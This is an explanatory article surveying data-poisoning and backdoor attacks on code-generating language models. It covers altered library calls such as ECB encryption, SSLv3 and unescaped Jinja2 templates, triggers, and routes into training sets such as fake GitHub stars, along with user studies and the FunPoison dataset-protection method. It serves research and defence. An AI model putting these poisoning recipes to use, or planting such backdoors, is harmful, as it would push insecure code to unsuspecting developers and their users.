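# Data Poisoning of Code-Generating Models Through Helper Functions and Library Calls

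## How code models learn from code and how their training data is poisoned

A code model is a language model that writes or completes program code. Programmers use code models through tools such as GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, which suggest code in response to a request or a few typed lines. The models learn from examples, most of them programs published on the internet, and they learn bad practices as readily as good ones. Data poisoning exploits this way of learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. If the attack works, the trained model gives people code that the attacker chose, even if they have had no contact with the attacker.

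To plant a poisoned example, an attacker can alter a call to a software library, as in the first published attack on code completion, or add a small helper or wrapper function. Either change can pass for ordinary programming, and its effect depends on how the model learns from the example during training.

### From public code to a code model

Developers build a code model in stages, of which pretraining is the first and largest. The model starts with random parameters (also called weights), the numbers that determine its output, and works through an enormous body of text and code. Software first cuts this material into tokens, short pieces such as a word, part of a name or a bracket. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters so that the token which really came next becomes more probable. Yang, Jiang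 and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, write this objective as a sum of log-probabilities to maximise. With the sign reversed it becomes a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

L_pre(θ) = − Σₜ log P_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens of one training document, θ is the model's parameters, and P_θ is the probability the model assigns to a token given all the earlier ones. Suppose the next three tokens in a file are `a`, `+` and `b`, and the model assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Using natural logarithms, their total loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02. If further training raises all three probabilities to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.32.

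Many code models also learn to fill gaps in code. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes fill-in-the-middle training, in which the model receives the beginning and end of a function and learns to produce the missing part. This suits code completion in an editor, where the cursor is often in the middle of a file.

Supervised fine-tuning comes later and uses far less data. Each example is now a pair, a prompt x and a completion y, the completion being the code that the model should produce after that prompt. The loss has nearly the same shape:

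L_ft(θ) = − Σₜ log P_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over only the completion's tokens, with the prompt as context. Standard practice weights these tokens equally, as *CODEBLOCK* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes, and the paper proposes scoring only selected pieces of code instead. Neither formula has a term for whether the code is correct or secure, or for who wrote it. If a completion contains an insecure call, learning to write that call lowers the model's loss. Poisoning can therefore succeed without any malfunction, because the training procedure treats a planted pair the same way as a genuine one.

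Real pipelines have more steps than these two. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes one used by Alibaba's Qwen Team. The team further trained a general pretrained model on trillions of tokens, including GitHub source code in 370 programming languages, pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and web pages about programming. About 600 billion of these tokens came from whole repositories, the project folders that hold related files, so that the model could learn how one file depends on another. The team then did supervised fine-tuning and trained specialist models further. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for its own attempts, for example when the code passes its tests. An attacker can try to poison any stage that takes in outside material.

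### Library calls, helpers and wrappers

A function is a named piece of code that a program can run whenever needed. A library is a collection of functions that other people have written, and a library call is the line where a program uses one of them. The following Python program averages a list of readings and skips the missing ones.

```python
import math

def drop_missing(readings):
    return [r for r in readings if r is not None]

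def total(values):
    return math.fsum(values)

def average(readings):
    kept = drop_missing(readings)
    return total(kept) / len(kept)
```

In the library call `math.fsum(values)`, `math` is the module, `fsum` is the function and `values` is the argument. `drop_missing` is a helper function because it does part of the work of `average`. `total` is also a helper function, specifically a wrapper function, because it does nothing except call an existing function. Wrappers are useful because, if the library changes, programmers can update the wrapper instead of every place that uses it.

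An altered library call has its function, module or argument replaced with another valid one. The program still runs, and honest programmers constantly make such replacements, for instance when they move from an old function to its successor. A malicious replacement can therefore be hard to recognize. A wrapper puts the library call inside another function, so someone who reads only `average` sees a call to `total` and has to look elsewhere to learn which library function does the adding.

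### The terms of an attack

A poisoned sample is a training example that an attacker has planted or changed. The payload is the code that the attacker wants the model to write, and in most studies it contains a known type of security flaw. The poison rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned, so 50 poisoned samples among 100,000 is a poison rate of 0.05%. Studies measure this share in different units. *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) counts samples, whereas *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) counts tokens. A few long files among many short ones can make the two figures differ widely. The rate also does not show the absolute number of poisoned samples, which matters because a near-constant number of poisoned documents can be enough to poison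 a model even as the training set grows.

A trigger is a feature of the prompt that makes a poisoned model write the payload. A backdoor is the learned behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present. The attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which the poisoned model writes the payload, but the figure depends on how the tester counts. For example, a tester might collect ten completions for each of 40 prompts and find the payload in 20 of the 400 completions, spread across 15 prompts. The success rate is then 5% if the tester counts completions, or 37.5% if the tester counts prompts with at least one completion containing the payload.

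An attack with a high success rate is still impractical if it makes the model visibly worse, because that would attract attention. Researchers therefore also measure how well the model handles clean prompts, which *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) calls clean performance. Wang and colleagues add a false trigger rate, the share of clean inputs on which the backdoor is activated by mistake.

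### With a trigger, without one, and two other attacks

Poisoning can work with or without a trigger, as Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) explain for code models in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*. With a trigger, the poisoned samples pair marked prompts with the payload, and the model behaves normally until the mark appears. Without one, the samples pair ordinary prompts with the payload, so any programmer working on the relevant task may receive it. A model poisoned this way on one programming task may still behave normally on an unrelated one. Terminology also varies. Yan and colleagues sometimes use "poisoning attack" only for the version without a trigger and sometimes for both, while Fendley and colleagues describe an attack that leaves the test input unchanged as having an "identity trigger".

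A defender can use ordinary test prompts to expose a model poisoned without a trigger, provided that the prompts cover the task the attack targets. A backdoored model can pass the same tests because the prompts don't contain its trigger.

Two other attacks can produce the same bad code. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in something the model reads while in use, such as a web page or document, and the model follows them as if they came from the user or the application's designer. The model's parameters do not change, and the effect lasts only while the text is in the model's input. In the second attack, which NIST classes as model poisoning, an attacker directly changes the parameters of a finished model, which the victim then downloads. This requires control of the model itself, which someone who only publishes code does not have.

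| Attack | What the attacker changes | What brings out the bad code |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning with a trigger | Training examples | A prompt that contains the trigger |
| Data poisoning without a trigger | Training examples | An ordinary prompt on the chosen task |
| Prompt injection | Text that the model reads during use | The presence of that text |
| Tampering with weights | The parameters of a finished model | A trigger or an ordinary prompt, as the attacker chooses |

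### How planted code reaches a training set

Public repositories are the most direct route for getting poisoned code into training data, because anyone can publish one. The Stack, an influential open dataset for code models, drew its first version from GitHub repositories with permissive licences. Its second version relies mainly on Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, and adds GitHub pull requests, issues and notebooks. An attacker can publish a repository and hope that a dataset's creators collect it, or propose a change to a project that they will probably collect. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) also mentions posting code on developer forums. Wang and colleagues consider these methods laborious and uncertain, since maintainers may refuse the change and dataset creators may never collect the repository. They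 therefore expect very low poison rates.

Text on ordinary web pages faces a longer series of obstacles. Graf and colleagues express the chance that a planted passage ends up in a training set as a product:

P(included) = P(page accepts outside text) × P(crawler's text keeps it) × P(filters let it through)

Each factor after the first is conditional on the steps before it. For public comments on web pages, the estimates are 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5%, which multiply to roughly 0.13%. This calculation is for general web text and is only weak evidence about source code, which developers collect and clean differently. It does show why an attacker without access to the pipeline can only influence the odds that a poisoned sample enters a training set, and why writing the sample is much easier than getting it included.

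An attacker can also poison a dataset directly by altering a copy and republishing it. This gives the attacker exact control over the poison rate, although Wang and colleagues think developers are unlikely to use data from an unknown publisher. Some publishers distribute only a list of web addresses, and an attacker may buy an expired domain on the list and put new content there. NIST recommends that publishers supply a cryptographic hash, or short fingerprint, of each file. Users can then detect files that were substituted later, but not code that was already bad when the publisher computed the hash.

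When developers reuse a popular dataset, whatever it contains can reach several models. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) and *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describe models trained on releases of Nemotron-Pretraining-Code, a collection published by another organisation. Neither paper indicates that the collection is poisoned, but both projects depend on the publisher's decisions about what to include, even though the daVinci-LLM developers also applied their own filters.

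Fine-tuning data often comes from outside the developer's organisation too. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) raises the possibility that some of the external contractors who supply it are hostile. Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining corpora, so one contributor can supply a larger share of the data.

Other models write a growing share of the training data. The German-English model was trained on five kinds of model-written material based on real code, including code reviews, rewritten programs and translations between programming languages. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, an earlier Qwen model rewrote web documents and produced question-and-answer pairs from them. A flaw in the original code could remain after rewriting, and a poisoned teacher model could introduce a new one. Because a model wrote the text, developers have no human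 author whose record they could check.

### Why popularity is a poor sign of safety

Developers cannot read billions of lines of code, so they rely on signals of quality, such as the number of stars GitHub users have given a repository. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), for example, took pull requests, issues and commits (saved changes) from repositories with more than ten stars. In Dark Reading's *Researchers Highlight How Poisoned LLMs Can Suggest Vulnerable Code*, the researcher Shenao Yan says about 600 stars are enough to place a repository among the top 5,000 for Python.

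People can buy GitHub stars. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched records from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred one project and then became inactive, and for groups of accounts that starred the same projects at almost the same time. It identified 6.0 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 repositories with fake-star campaigns. One malware repository had 111 stars, of which at least 109 looked fake. Most of the fake stars promoted short-lived repositories meant to trick people into running malware, so the study is evidence that stars are easy to buy, but not that anyone has bought them to poison a code model.

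Even genuine stars do not show that a project's code is safe. They measure attention, and He and colleagues cite earlier work in which star counts correlated only moderately with actual use. Popular projects also contain honest mistakes. Public code already includes many vulnerabilities that nobody planted, so an insecure suggestion from a code model is weak evidence of an attack.

### What attacker and defender are assumed to know

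A threat model is a set of assumptions about an attacker. In the usual one for code models, the attacker controls only a small part of the training data and can't change the training program, the model's design or its parameters. The attacker wants the model to produce the payload in the chosen circumstances and seem normal otherwise.

Assumptions about what the attacker knows vary more. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker knows the whole system, black-box when the attacker knows almost nothing about it, and gray-box in between. Graf and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot see the developer's data but can run the filtering tools that developers have published. Fendley and colleagues note that many data-poisoning papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can therefore test the attack in advance. An attacker without that knowledge might do considerably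 worse than those papers report.

A defender's options depend on their access to the model and its training data. The developer can inspect the training data, remove suspicious samples and train again, but does not know which samples are poisoned or whether any are. Someone who downloads an open model can examine its parameters, but usually not its training data. A customer of an online service can only send prompts and read the answers. Yan and colleagues design their defense for this last case, where the defender knows neither the trigger nor the training data. The defender must supply clean prompts on which a sound model would write secure code, and must choose in advance which types of security flaw to look for, so other types go unexamined.

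## Altered library calls in training examples

An attacker who alters a library call replaces it with one that is valid but weaker. The new call might use an outdated encryption setting or switch off a check the library would otherwise make. The attacker leaves the rest of the file unchanged.

Because the lines before the call are unchanged, training makes the model more likely to produce the replacement call after similar lines. A programmer who later types such lines may get the replacement as a suggestion. How often this happens depends partly on how many clean examples of similar code the training data contains.

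### Learning from two versions of a call

In Python's standard logging library, `warn` is an old name for `warning`, and both do the same thing. This harmless pair of calls can illustrate the arithmetic.

```python
logger.warning("Disk almost full")  # call A
logger.warn("Disk almost full")     # call B
```

Suppose that 1,000 training files contain the same lines up to `logger.`, after which 900 continue with call A and 100 with call B. Treat each function name as a single token, and let p be the probability that the model assigns to A. The loss on that token, over all the files, is

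L(p) = −900 log p − 100 log(1 − p)

The loss is smallest, about 325, at p = 0.9. A model that was almost certain of A, with p = 0.99, would have a loss of about 470, because each of the 100 files with B would add 4.6.

At p = 0.9, a file with B shifts the model's probabilities nine times as much as a file with A, because the model gave B a low probability. There are nine times as many files with A, so the shifts cancel out.

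A model that matched these frequencies exactly would write B a tenth of the time when sampling, which means picking each token at random in proportion to its probability. If it always took the most likely token, it would never write B. Many tools work between these extremes, using a setting called temperature that can shift probability toward the more likely tokens before sampling. At a temperature of 0.6, B's share in this example drops from 10% to 2.5%. But someone who samples ten completions at the original 10% has a 65% chance of seeing B at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

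Real models depart from this calculation for several reasons. Files almost never share exactly the same context, so a model has to generalise from similar ones, and small details can change the probabilities a lot. If all 100 files with B carried one company's copyright notice, the model could learn to write B nearly always below that notice and rarely elsewhere, even though B's overall share was still a tenth. Backdoors rely on this kind of link between a detail in the context and the model's output. Fine-tuning also starts from a model already shaped by pretraining, and it usually stops after a few passes through the data, before the probabilities have settled. Finally, large models can memorise rare examples, which gives a few files disproportionate influence.

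### The first attack on code completion

*You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) presented the first published attack on code completion. The attack is now mainly of historical interest because the two completers it targeted were tiny by present standards. One was Pythia, a design Microsoft had used in its Visual Studio editor. It represented a program as a tree of its parts and predicted only attributes, the names that follow a dot, such as `fsum` in `math.fsum`. The other was GPT-2, a general language model with a little over 100 million parameters. The researchers trained both on Python code from 2,800 popular GitHub repositories.

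The researchers attacked three security settings:

- **Encryption mode.** The AES cipher works on fixed-size blocks of data, and the programmer has to choose how it treats a series of them. The poisoned samples chose ECB, a mode that encrypts each block separately. Identical blocks then look identical after encryption, which reveals patterns in the message.
- **SSL version.** SSL and its successor TLS protect internet connections. The poisoned samples chose SSLv3, an obsolete version that attackers can break. Python's naming helped to hide the change: the usual choice at the time was `PROTOCOL_SSLv23`, which despite its name selected the newer TLS protocols, and it differs from the name of the SSLv3 setting by one character.
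- **Password-based encryption.** A program can turn a password into an encryption key by running a hash function many times, which slows down anyone trying to guess the password. The poisoned samples used far fewer rounds than the 1,000 that the paper gives as a minimum. Pythia could not predict numbers, so only GPT-2 faced this attack.

In the untargeted version, the attacker wanted the model to suggest the insecure option to every programmer choosing one of these settings. In the targeted version, the attacker wanted it to do so only in files from one repository. The trigger was text that recurred in those files, by which the model could recognise them. Schuster and colleagues use "trigger" more broadly to mean the coding situation itself, so by their definition even the untargeted attack has one.

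To test the untargeted attack, they inserted lines that chose one of the settings into 1,500 unseen files. They then recorded how much probability the completer assigned to the insecure option, which they call its confidence, and how often that option was the first suggestion. These are the results when the attacker could only add files to the training data:

| Completer and setting | Confidence in the insecure option, before → after | Insecure option suggested first, before → after |
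|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, encryption mode | 7.8% → 88.2% | 0.0% → 100.0% |
| GPT-2, SSL version | 21.4% → 60.9% | 2.2% → 90.5% |
| GPT-2, password-based encryption | 8.0% → 24.5% | 0.6% → 77.4% |
| Pythia, encryption mode | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Pythia, SSL version | 0.0% → 36.9% | 0.0% → 39.5% |

Before the attack, GPT-2 gave ECB nearly 8% of the probability but never suggested it first, much like call B in the logging example. In the password test, the insecure option came first in most files with an average confidence of 24.5%, because it only had to be more probable than each of the other numbers in the model's vocabulary. The table also shows that the clean GPT-2 already gave SSLv3 more than a fifth of the probability, because SSLv3 was still common in older code.

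Targeting worked less well. With GPT-2, the poisoned completer suggested ECB first in 49.5% of files from the chosen repositories, but also in 22.0% of other files. Pythia's SSL results showed a clearer difference, at 96.7% and 11.7%. Some of the paper's most striking figures come from changing the trained model's weights directly, not from data poisoning. With GPT-2, this method separated the two groups much better, putting ECB first in 73.6% of the chosen files and 0.3% of the others. In one such test, on a music downloader, the clean model gave the more secure CBC mode 92.9% and ECB 3.8%, while the attacked model gave ECB 100.0%.

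Poisoning did not visibly reduce the completers' overall accuracy. The clean GPT-2 had the right attribute among its first five suggestions 92.7% of the time, and the poisoned versions scored between 92.6% and 92.9%. Pythia scored 88.5% when clean and 88.5% to 88.8% when poisoned. But accuracy fell on other attributes of the targeted libraries, where the share of correct first suggestions dropped on average from 41% to 29% for SSL and from 60% to 50% for AES. A general benchmark would not have shown this drop, because so few of its lines use those libraries.

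### The Flask test case

Pythia-type completers fill in one name at a time. Newer code models write whole lines and functions, so an attacker can try to replace a complete call. The best-known test of this attack uses Flask, a popular Python web framework.

A Flask program usually produces a web page by filling in a template, an HTML file with gaps for details such as the visitor's name. Flask's `render_template` function uses the Jinja2 library and by default turns on auto-escaping, which makes any HTML in the inserted details harmless. A program can also call Jinja2 directly, which is valid code but leaves auto-escaping off unless the programmer turns it on. A visitor who enters a script instead of a name may then be able to make it run in other people's browsers, an attack called cross-site scripting.

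The two calls look alike because both take a template, fill in the same details and return a page. Ordinary input produces identical pages, so normal use of the website would not expose the change. The calls differ in a default setting that appears in neither line, so a reader has to know both libraries to notice it.

The case comes from *TROJANPUZZLE* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023), which used the plain replacement of one call by another as a baseline. An existing static-analysis rule caught every poisoned file made this way for the Flask case, and the paper mainly covers attacks that disguise the call. For the baseline, the researchers fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model from Salesforce's CodeGen family on 80,000 Python files, 160 of them poisoned. They then cut 40 unseen files off just before the secure call and asked the model to continue them.

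The Flask replacement was one of four the researchers tried. The others involved sending files to a website's visitors, loading data in the YAML format, and querying a database. On average across the four, the models wrote the payload in at least one of ten completions for 41.9% of the prompts. The same models wrote it in at least one of 50 completions for 56.9% of the prompts.

Flask was the hardest of the four cases. Aghakhani and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the insecure call, which they found only seven times in 18,310 repositories, compared with 504 for the insecure file-sending call and 87 for the YAML one. The model had probably seen little of it in pretraining and so initially assigned it a very low probability. Secure examples in the clean code may also have made the attack harder. In one portion of their data, 1,345 files used the secure Flask call and only 88 used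 the secure file-sending call. But this can't fully explain the difference, because 862 files used the secure YAML call and the YAML attack was still among the most successful.

The same experiments show that real models can be far from matching the frequencies in their training data. The researchers doubled the fine-tuning set to 160,000 files but kept the same 160 poisoned ones, which halved the poison rate. In the logging example, doubling the files with call A would cut B's share from 10% to about 5%, and the chance of seeing B in ten completions from 65% to 42%. The measured success rate fell only from 41.9% to 36.3%. Aghakhani and colleagues attribute this to large models' ability to memorise rare data. Their 160 poisoned files were copies of ten programs, which probably made memorising easier. More training on the same files did not bring the model closer to a fixed frequency either,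 as the average success rate had fallen to 36.9% by the third pass.

Later researchers have kept the Flask case as a standard test. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, tested it alongside two cases that alter an argument instead of a whole call. In one, a program that fetches web pages stops checking whether the site's security certificate is genuine. In the other, a server accepts connections from every network it can reach. With 20 poisoned samples among 80,000 clean ones, plain replacement succeeded on 52% of prompts in the Flask case, 89% in the certificate case and 85% in the server case. Flask was again the hardest, though these figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because Gao and colleagues added a fixed comment to the prompt as a trigger.

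### Replacement without a trigger

An attacker also doesn't need a trigger to poison a model that writes code from plain English descriptions. In *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2024) used 823 pairs of English descriptions and short pieces of Python. For 255 of the pairs, they had both a secure and an insecure version of the code. They poisoned a sample by keeping the description and replacing the secure version with the insecure one.

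The security flaws in the paper fall into three groups. In the first, taint propagation, a program passes unchecked user input to a sensitive function. The second is insecure configuration, such as accepting invalid certificates. The third is data protection, which includes weak encryption and sending private data unencrypted. Data protection flaws are closest to a simple altered call, because changing one function name or argument is often enough to create one. One of the paper's examples halves the length of an encryption key. Taint propagation flaws tend to spread over several lines.

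The researchers trained three models. CodeBERT and CodeT5+ had already gone through pretraining on code, while a simpler network called Seq2Seq started from nothing. For each run they poisoned between 5 and 40 samples, or 0.7% to 5.8% of the training set, always from one group of flaws. They tested each model on about 33 descriptions per group and inspected every answer by hand, since many of the snippets were too short for automatic tools. With no poisoning, none of the models wrote any insecure code. With 20 poisoned samples, or 2.9%, the attack success rates were:

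| Model | Taint propagation | Insecure configuration | Data protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 41.2% | 36.4% | 33.3% |
| CodeBERT | 11.8% | 27.3% | 33.3% |
| Seq2Seq | 8.8% | 9.1% | 6.1% |

The success rate reached about 81% at the highest poison rates. Across all 72 combinations of model, flaw group and poison rate, the poison rate accounted for 37% of the variation in success, the choice of model for 35%, and the flaw group for less than 4%. Cotroneo and colleagues conclude that the kind of flaw hardly matters. Still, data protection flaws had the highest average success rate, at 28.5%, and taint problems the lowest, at 18.9%. The researchers think taint problems are harder to reproduce because the code is longer. This would fit the idea that a model learns a one-word change more easily than a change of several lines, but the evidence is thin because there were so few test prompts.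 The 41.2% in the table, for example, is 14 answers out of 34.

Cotroneo and colleagues also describe the attack on the two pretrained models as hard to detect, because poisoning did not make their code significantly less correct. They scored correctness from 0 to 100% by how closely the characters of each answer matched a reference solution. CodeBERT scored 46.0% before poisoning and an average of 46.6% after it, and CodeT5+ went from 48.2% to 47.6%. This measure is only a rough substitute for running the code, and the clean models' scores were already low. Seq2Seq's score rose from 26.8% to 29.7%. The insecure snippets were shorter on average, since they often left out a security check, and were easier for the weak model to generate.

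The size of the dataset and the age of the models limit how far these numbers apply to current systems. The experiment more closely resembles a company fine-tuning a small model on a few hundred downloaded examples.

### Whether developers notice

An insecure suggestion does no harm if the programmer rejects it. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested whether programmers reject such suggestions. The researchers first surveyed 238 people online, most of them computer science students, and found that 95% had used an AI coding tool. Of those who replied to a follow-up email, 91.9% said they were unfamiliar with poisoning attacks.

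The researchers then brought in 30 professional developers from three companies, 12 of whom worked in cybersecurity, and divided them into three groups of ten. One group had a completion tool, which suggested the next piece of code as they typed. Another had a generation tool, which wrote code from a description in English. The third had no AI tool. All three groups could search the internet. Both tools ran on a CodeGen model that the researchers had poisoned, and they didn't tell the participants until afterwards.

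Each developer had to encrypt social security numbers, fetch student records from a database, and look up the internet address of a website. The encryption task tested the choice of key and the choice of encryption mode. For the mode, the poisoned tools suggested ECB, which Schuster and colleagues had also used. The table gives the share of developers whose finished code was insecure and, in brackets, the share who had taken the insecure code from the tool.

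| Security decision | Generation tool | Completion tool | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Encryption mode | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| Database query | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| Address lookup | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

Most users of the generation tool skimmed the code, checked that it produced the right output and submitted it. Those with the completion tool often began by searching the internet and copying an example, so they saw fewer of the tool's suggestions. One security specialist first chose a secure encryption mode, then ran into an unrelated error and accepted the tool's suggestion of the insecure ECB mode while fixing it. Specialists did no better than the others overall, and none of the eight who had an AI tool used a secure encryption key.

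On the database task, developers without an AI tool did just as badly as those with the poisoned one. The insecure way of writing that query is a common mistake, and poisoning did not measurably increase it. The differences are large for the other decisions, but the study had no group with a clean AI tool, so some of the gap could come from relying on any assistant, poisoned or not. The bracketed figures are more direct evidence because they count insecure code that came from the poisoned suggestions.

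Oh and colleagues note that the tasks were unrelated to the participants' real work, and that some developers blamed time pressure for their lack of care. The developers also worked alone. In a company, a colleague might review the code or run a static-analysis tool on it before release, and the study did not test how many of the insecure calls these checks would have missed.

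## Helper and wrapper functions added to training examples

An altered library call replaces a line that the program needed anyway. An attacker can also leave every existing line unchanged and add new code, such as a small function or a few statements. The program still returns the right answers, so its tests still pass.

Some researchers try to protect a dataset by adding useless code to it, so that a model trained on it writes worse programs. Others imitate an attacker who wants a model's answers to contain extra code but still work.

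### Three forms of added code

A completion can define and call a helper function, such as `drop_missing` in the averaging program shown earlier, or put a wrapper function, such as `total`, in front of an existing call. It can also contain extra statements placed straight into a function that was already correct. Here is the main function of the same program with a harmless logging line added:

```python
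def average(readings):
    kept = drop_missing(readings)
    logger.debug("Averaging readings")  # extra statement
    return total(kept) / len(kept)
```

Most public experiments have tested extra statements. One project, FunPoison, mixes extra statements with small helper classes that do nothing. Wrapper functions are the least studied of the three. In many other backdoor studies, inert code is the trigger in the model's input, as *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* explains, rather than something the model learns to write.

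### Why working code can teach an unwanted habit

A unit test runs a function on a chosen input and checks the result. Both versions of `average` would pass a test on `[2, None, 4]`, since both return 3. Compiling is a weaker check because it only confirms that the code follows the rules of the language.

However, the logging line's tokens count as much as any others in the training loss. Suppose the line has eight tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.01 and each of the other seven 0.9. The line then adds 4.6 + 0.7 = 5.3 to the loss. If training raises the first token's probability to 0.1, the line adds 2.3 + 0.7 = 3.0. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the first token. The rest of the line is easy to predict once it has begun, so the model mainly has to learn when to start writing it.

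Models can also learn bad coding practices this way without any attacker. A "code smell" is poor design in code that still works, such as a function with twenty parameters. In *Clean Code, Better Models*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a static-analysis tool on the Python part of CodeSearchNet, a collection of GitHub functions paired with descriptions. It found over 200,000 smells in about 450,000 functions, and roughly two-thirds of the smells were breaches of naming conventions. The researchers then used a language model to clean up the dataset. Fine-tuning on the cleaned version reduced smells in the code models wrote by 79.6% for DeepSeek-V2 and 83.1% for Qwen-Coder, while fine-tuning on the original version increased them. This is good evidence that smells in the training data caused smells in the models' code. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) found that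 smells in model-written code correlate closely with those in human code, which is weaker evidence for the same conclusion because the study didn't change the training data.

### FunPoison's design

FunPoison uses the same effect on purpose. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed it in *Train in Vain* for dataset owners who publish Java code for people to use but don't want anyone to train a model on it without permission. The aim is to deter such training, since there is little point in taking the data if fine-tuning on it doesn't improve a model. The paper therefore treats the person who trains the model as the attacker and the person who poisons the data as the defender, which reverses the usual roles.

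The software first collects single statements from real Java code and repairs each one until it compiles on its own, sometimes by adding a stand-in class with empty methods. It discards any statement that could have a noticeable effect, such as writing to a file, ending a function early or changing shared data. It then inserts up to three of the remaining statements into each chosen function, at points where they run without changing the result, and adds code that makes trivial use of their variables.

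In the paper's examples, the added code is a small class with an empty method, plus a few lines in the original function that call the method. The method is structured like a helper function but does nothing. It isn't a wrapper because it contains no existing call.

To check that programs still worked, Xiao and colleagues changed 191 of the 1,908 functions in Apache Commons Lang, a large Java library. The changed library passed all 57,764 of its tests. Another check used 984 programs, made up of six copies of each of 164 tasks. Every program compiled and gave the same output as before, and running time rose by about 2%.

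### What FunPoison did to the models

In the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B on 100,000 Java functions from CodeSearchNet, of which FunPoison had changed 1%, 10%, 50% or nominally 100%. The last figure was actually 80.3%, because some functions have no suitable place for a fragment. They then tested the models on the Java part of HumanEval-X, which has 164 programming tasks with unit tests.

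Fine-tuning on clean data raised the share of tasks that the model solved at the first attempt from 31% (about 51 tasks) to 38% (about 62). With 10% of the functions poisoned, the share fell to 20% (about 33), which is 18 fewer tasks than before fine-tuning. The table also includes three other tests, one of them on MBPP, a second set of programming problems. In all of them the model always chose the most likely token.

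| Model and test | Before fine-tuning | After clean data | After 10% poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, HumanEval-X | 31% | 38% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, MBPP | 31% | 41% | 16% |
| CodeLlama-7B, HumanEval-X | 29% | 31% | 23% |
| CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, HumanEval-X | 30% | 38% | 30% |

The size of the effect varied. CodeLlama-7B-Instruct lost its gain but did not fall below its starting level. StarCoderBase-1B dropped back to roughly its starting level with only 1% of the functions poisoned. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B also ended near its starting level. The researchers fine-tuned that model with LoRA, a method that needs less compute and trains a small set of additional parameters while leaving the original ones fixed.

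The result for CodeLlama-7B looks weaker when the model gets several attempts. At a temperature of 0.2, it solved 49% of the tasks within five attempts before fine-tuning, 41% after fine-tuning on clean CodeSearchNet data and 42% after poisoned fine-tuning. Clean fine-tuning itself lowered the score, so there was no gain for the poison to remove.

### Whether the position of the fragments matters

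An ablation is an experiment that changes or removes one part of a method to find out what that part contributes. In FunPoison's most informative ablation, the researchers put the same fragments inside a branch whose condition is always false, so they never ran. With 10% of the functions changed this way, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B solved 38% of the tasks, the same as after clean fine-tuning. At 50% and 100%, it solved 34% and 35%, which suggests that the fragments' presence in the dataset did little damage by itself.

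The variety of the fragments mattered much less. When the researchers drew them from a pool of 100, the model solved 20% of the tasks, the same share as with a pool of about 8,000. With a pool of 1,000, it solved 15%. Adding more fragments to each function increased the damage until there were three per function, and made little difference after that.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the damage to next-token training. The fragments have no effect when the program runs, but the loss includes their tokens, so the model learns to write similar fragments in the middle of working code. The researchers call this execution-path supervision. As evidence, they counted cases where an answer contained patterns typical of the fragments. At a poison rate of 10%, 755 of 785 such cases failed the tests. They acknowledge that this correlation doesn't show that the fragments caused the failures. The count is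 also hard to reconcile with the reported pass rate of 20% across 820 answers, because 755 failed answers would leave at most 65 that passed, or 8%. Perhaps the count includes some answers more than once.

Next-token training alone also can't explain why the dead branches were harmless, because the loss includes tokens inside a branch that never runs, and a model doesn't execute its training examples. The model may learn to write the fragments only after an always-false condition, which it rarely has reason to produce. Missing definitions may also contribute, since an answer that uses a stand-in class without defining it won't compile in Java. The researchers' counts don't separate answers that failed to compile from answers that ran and gave a wrong result.

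All the experiments involve fine-tuning on Java code. Xiao and colleagues leave open what would happen in large-scale pretraining or reinforcement learning. Filters removed some of the poisoned functions, but models trained on what remained still did worse than they had before fine-tuning. Because the same method could sabotage legitimate training, they advise against using it by default in collaborative open-source projects. They recommend that owners label poisoned datasets openly and give authorised users a clean copy.

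### CoProtector, the earlier attempt

The idea of poisoning one's own code dates from the release of GitHub Copilot, which was trained on public repositories regardless of their licences. In *CoProtector*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2021) proposed that developers add poisoned samples to their repositories along with a clear notice. A company that respected the notice would skip the repository and avoid the poison. Some developers could even bluff by posting the notice without adding any poison.

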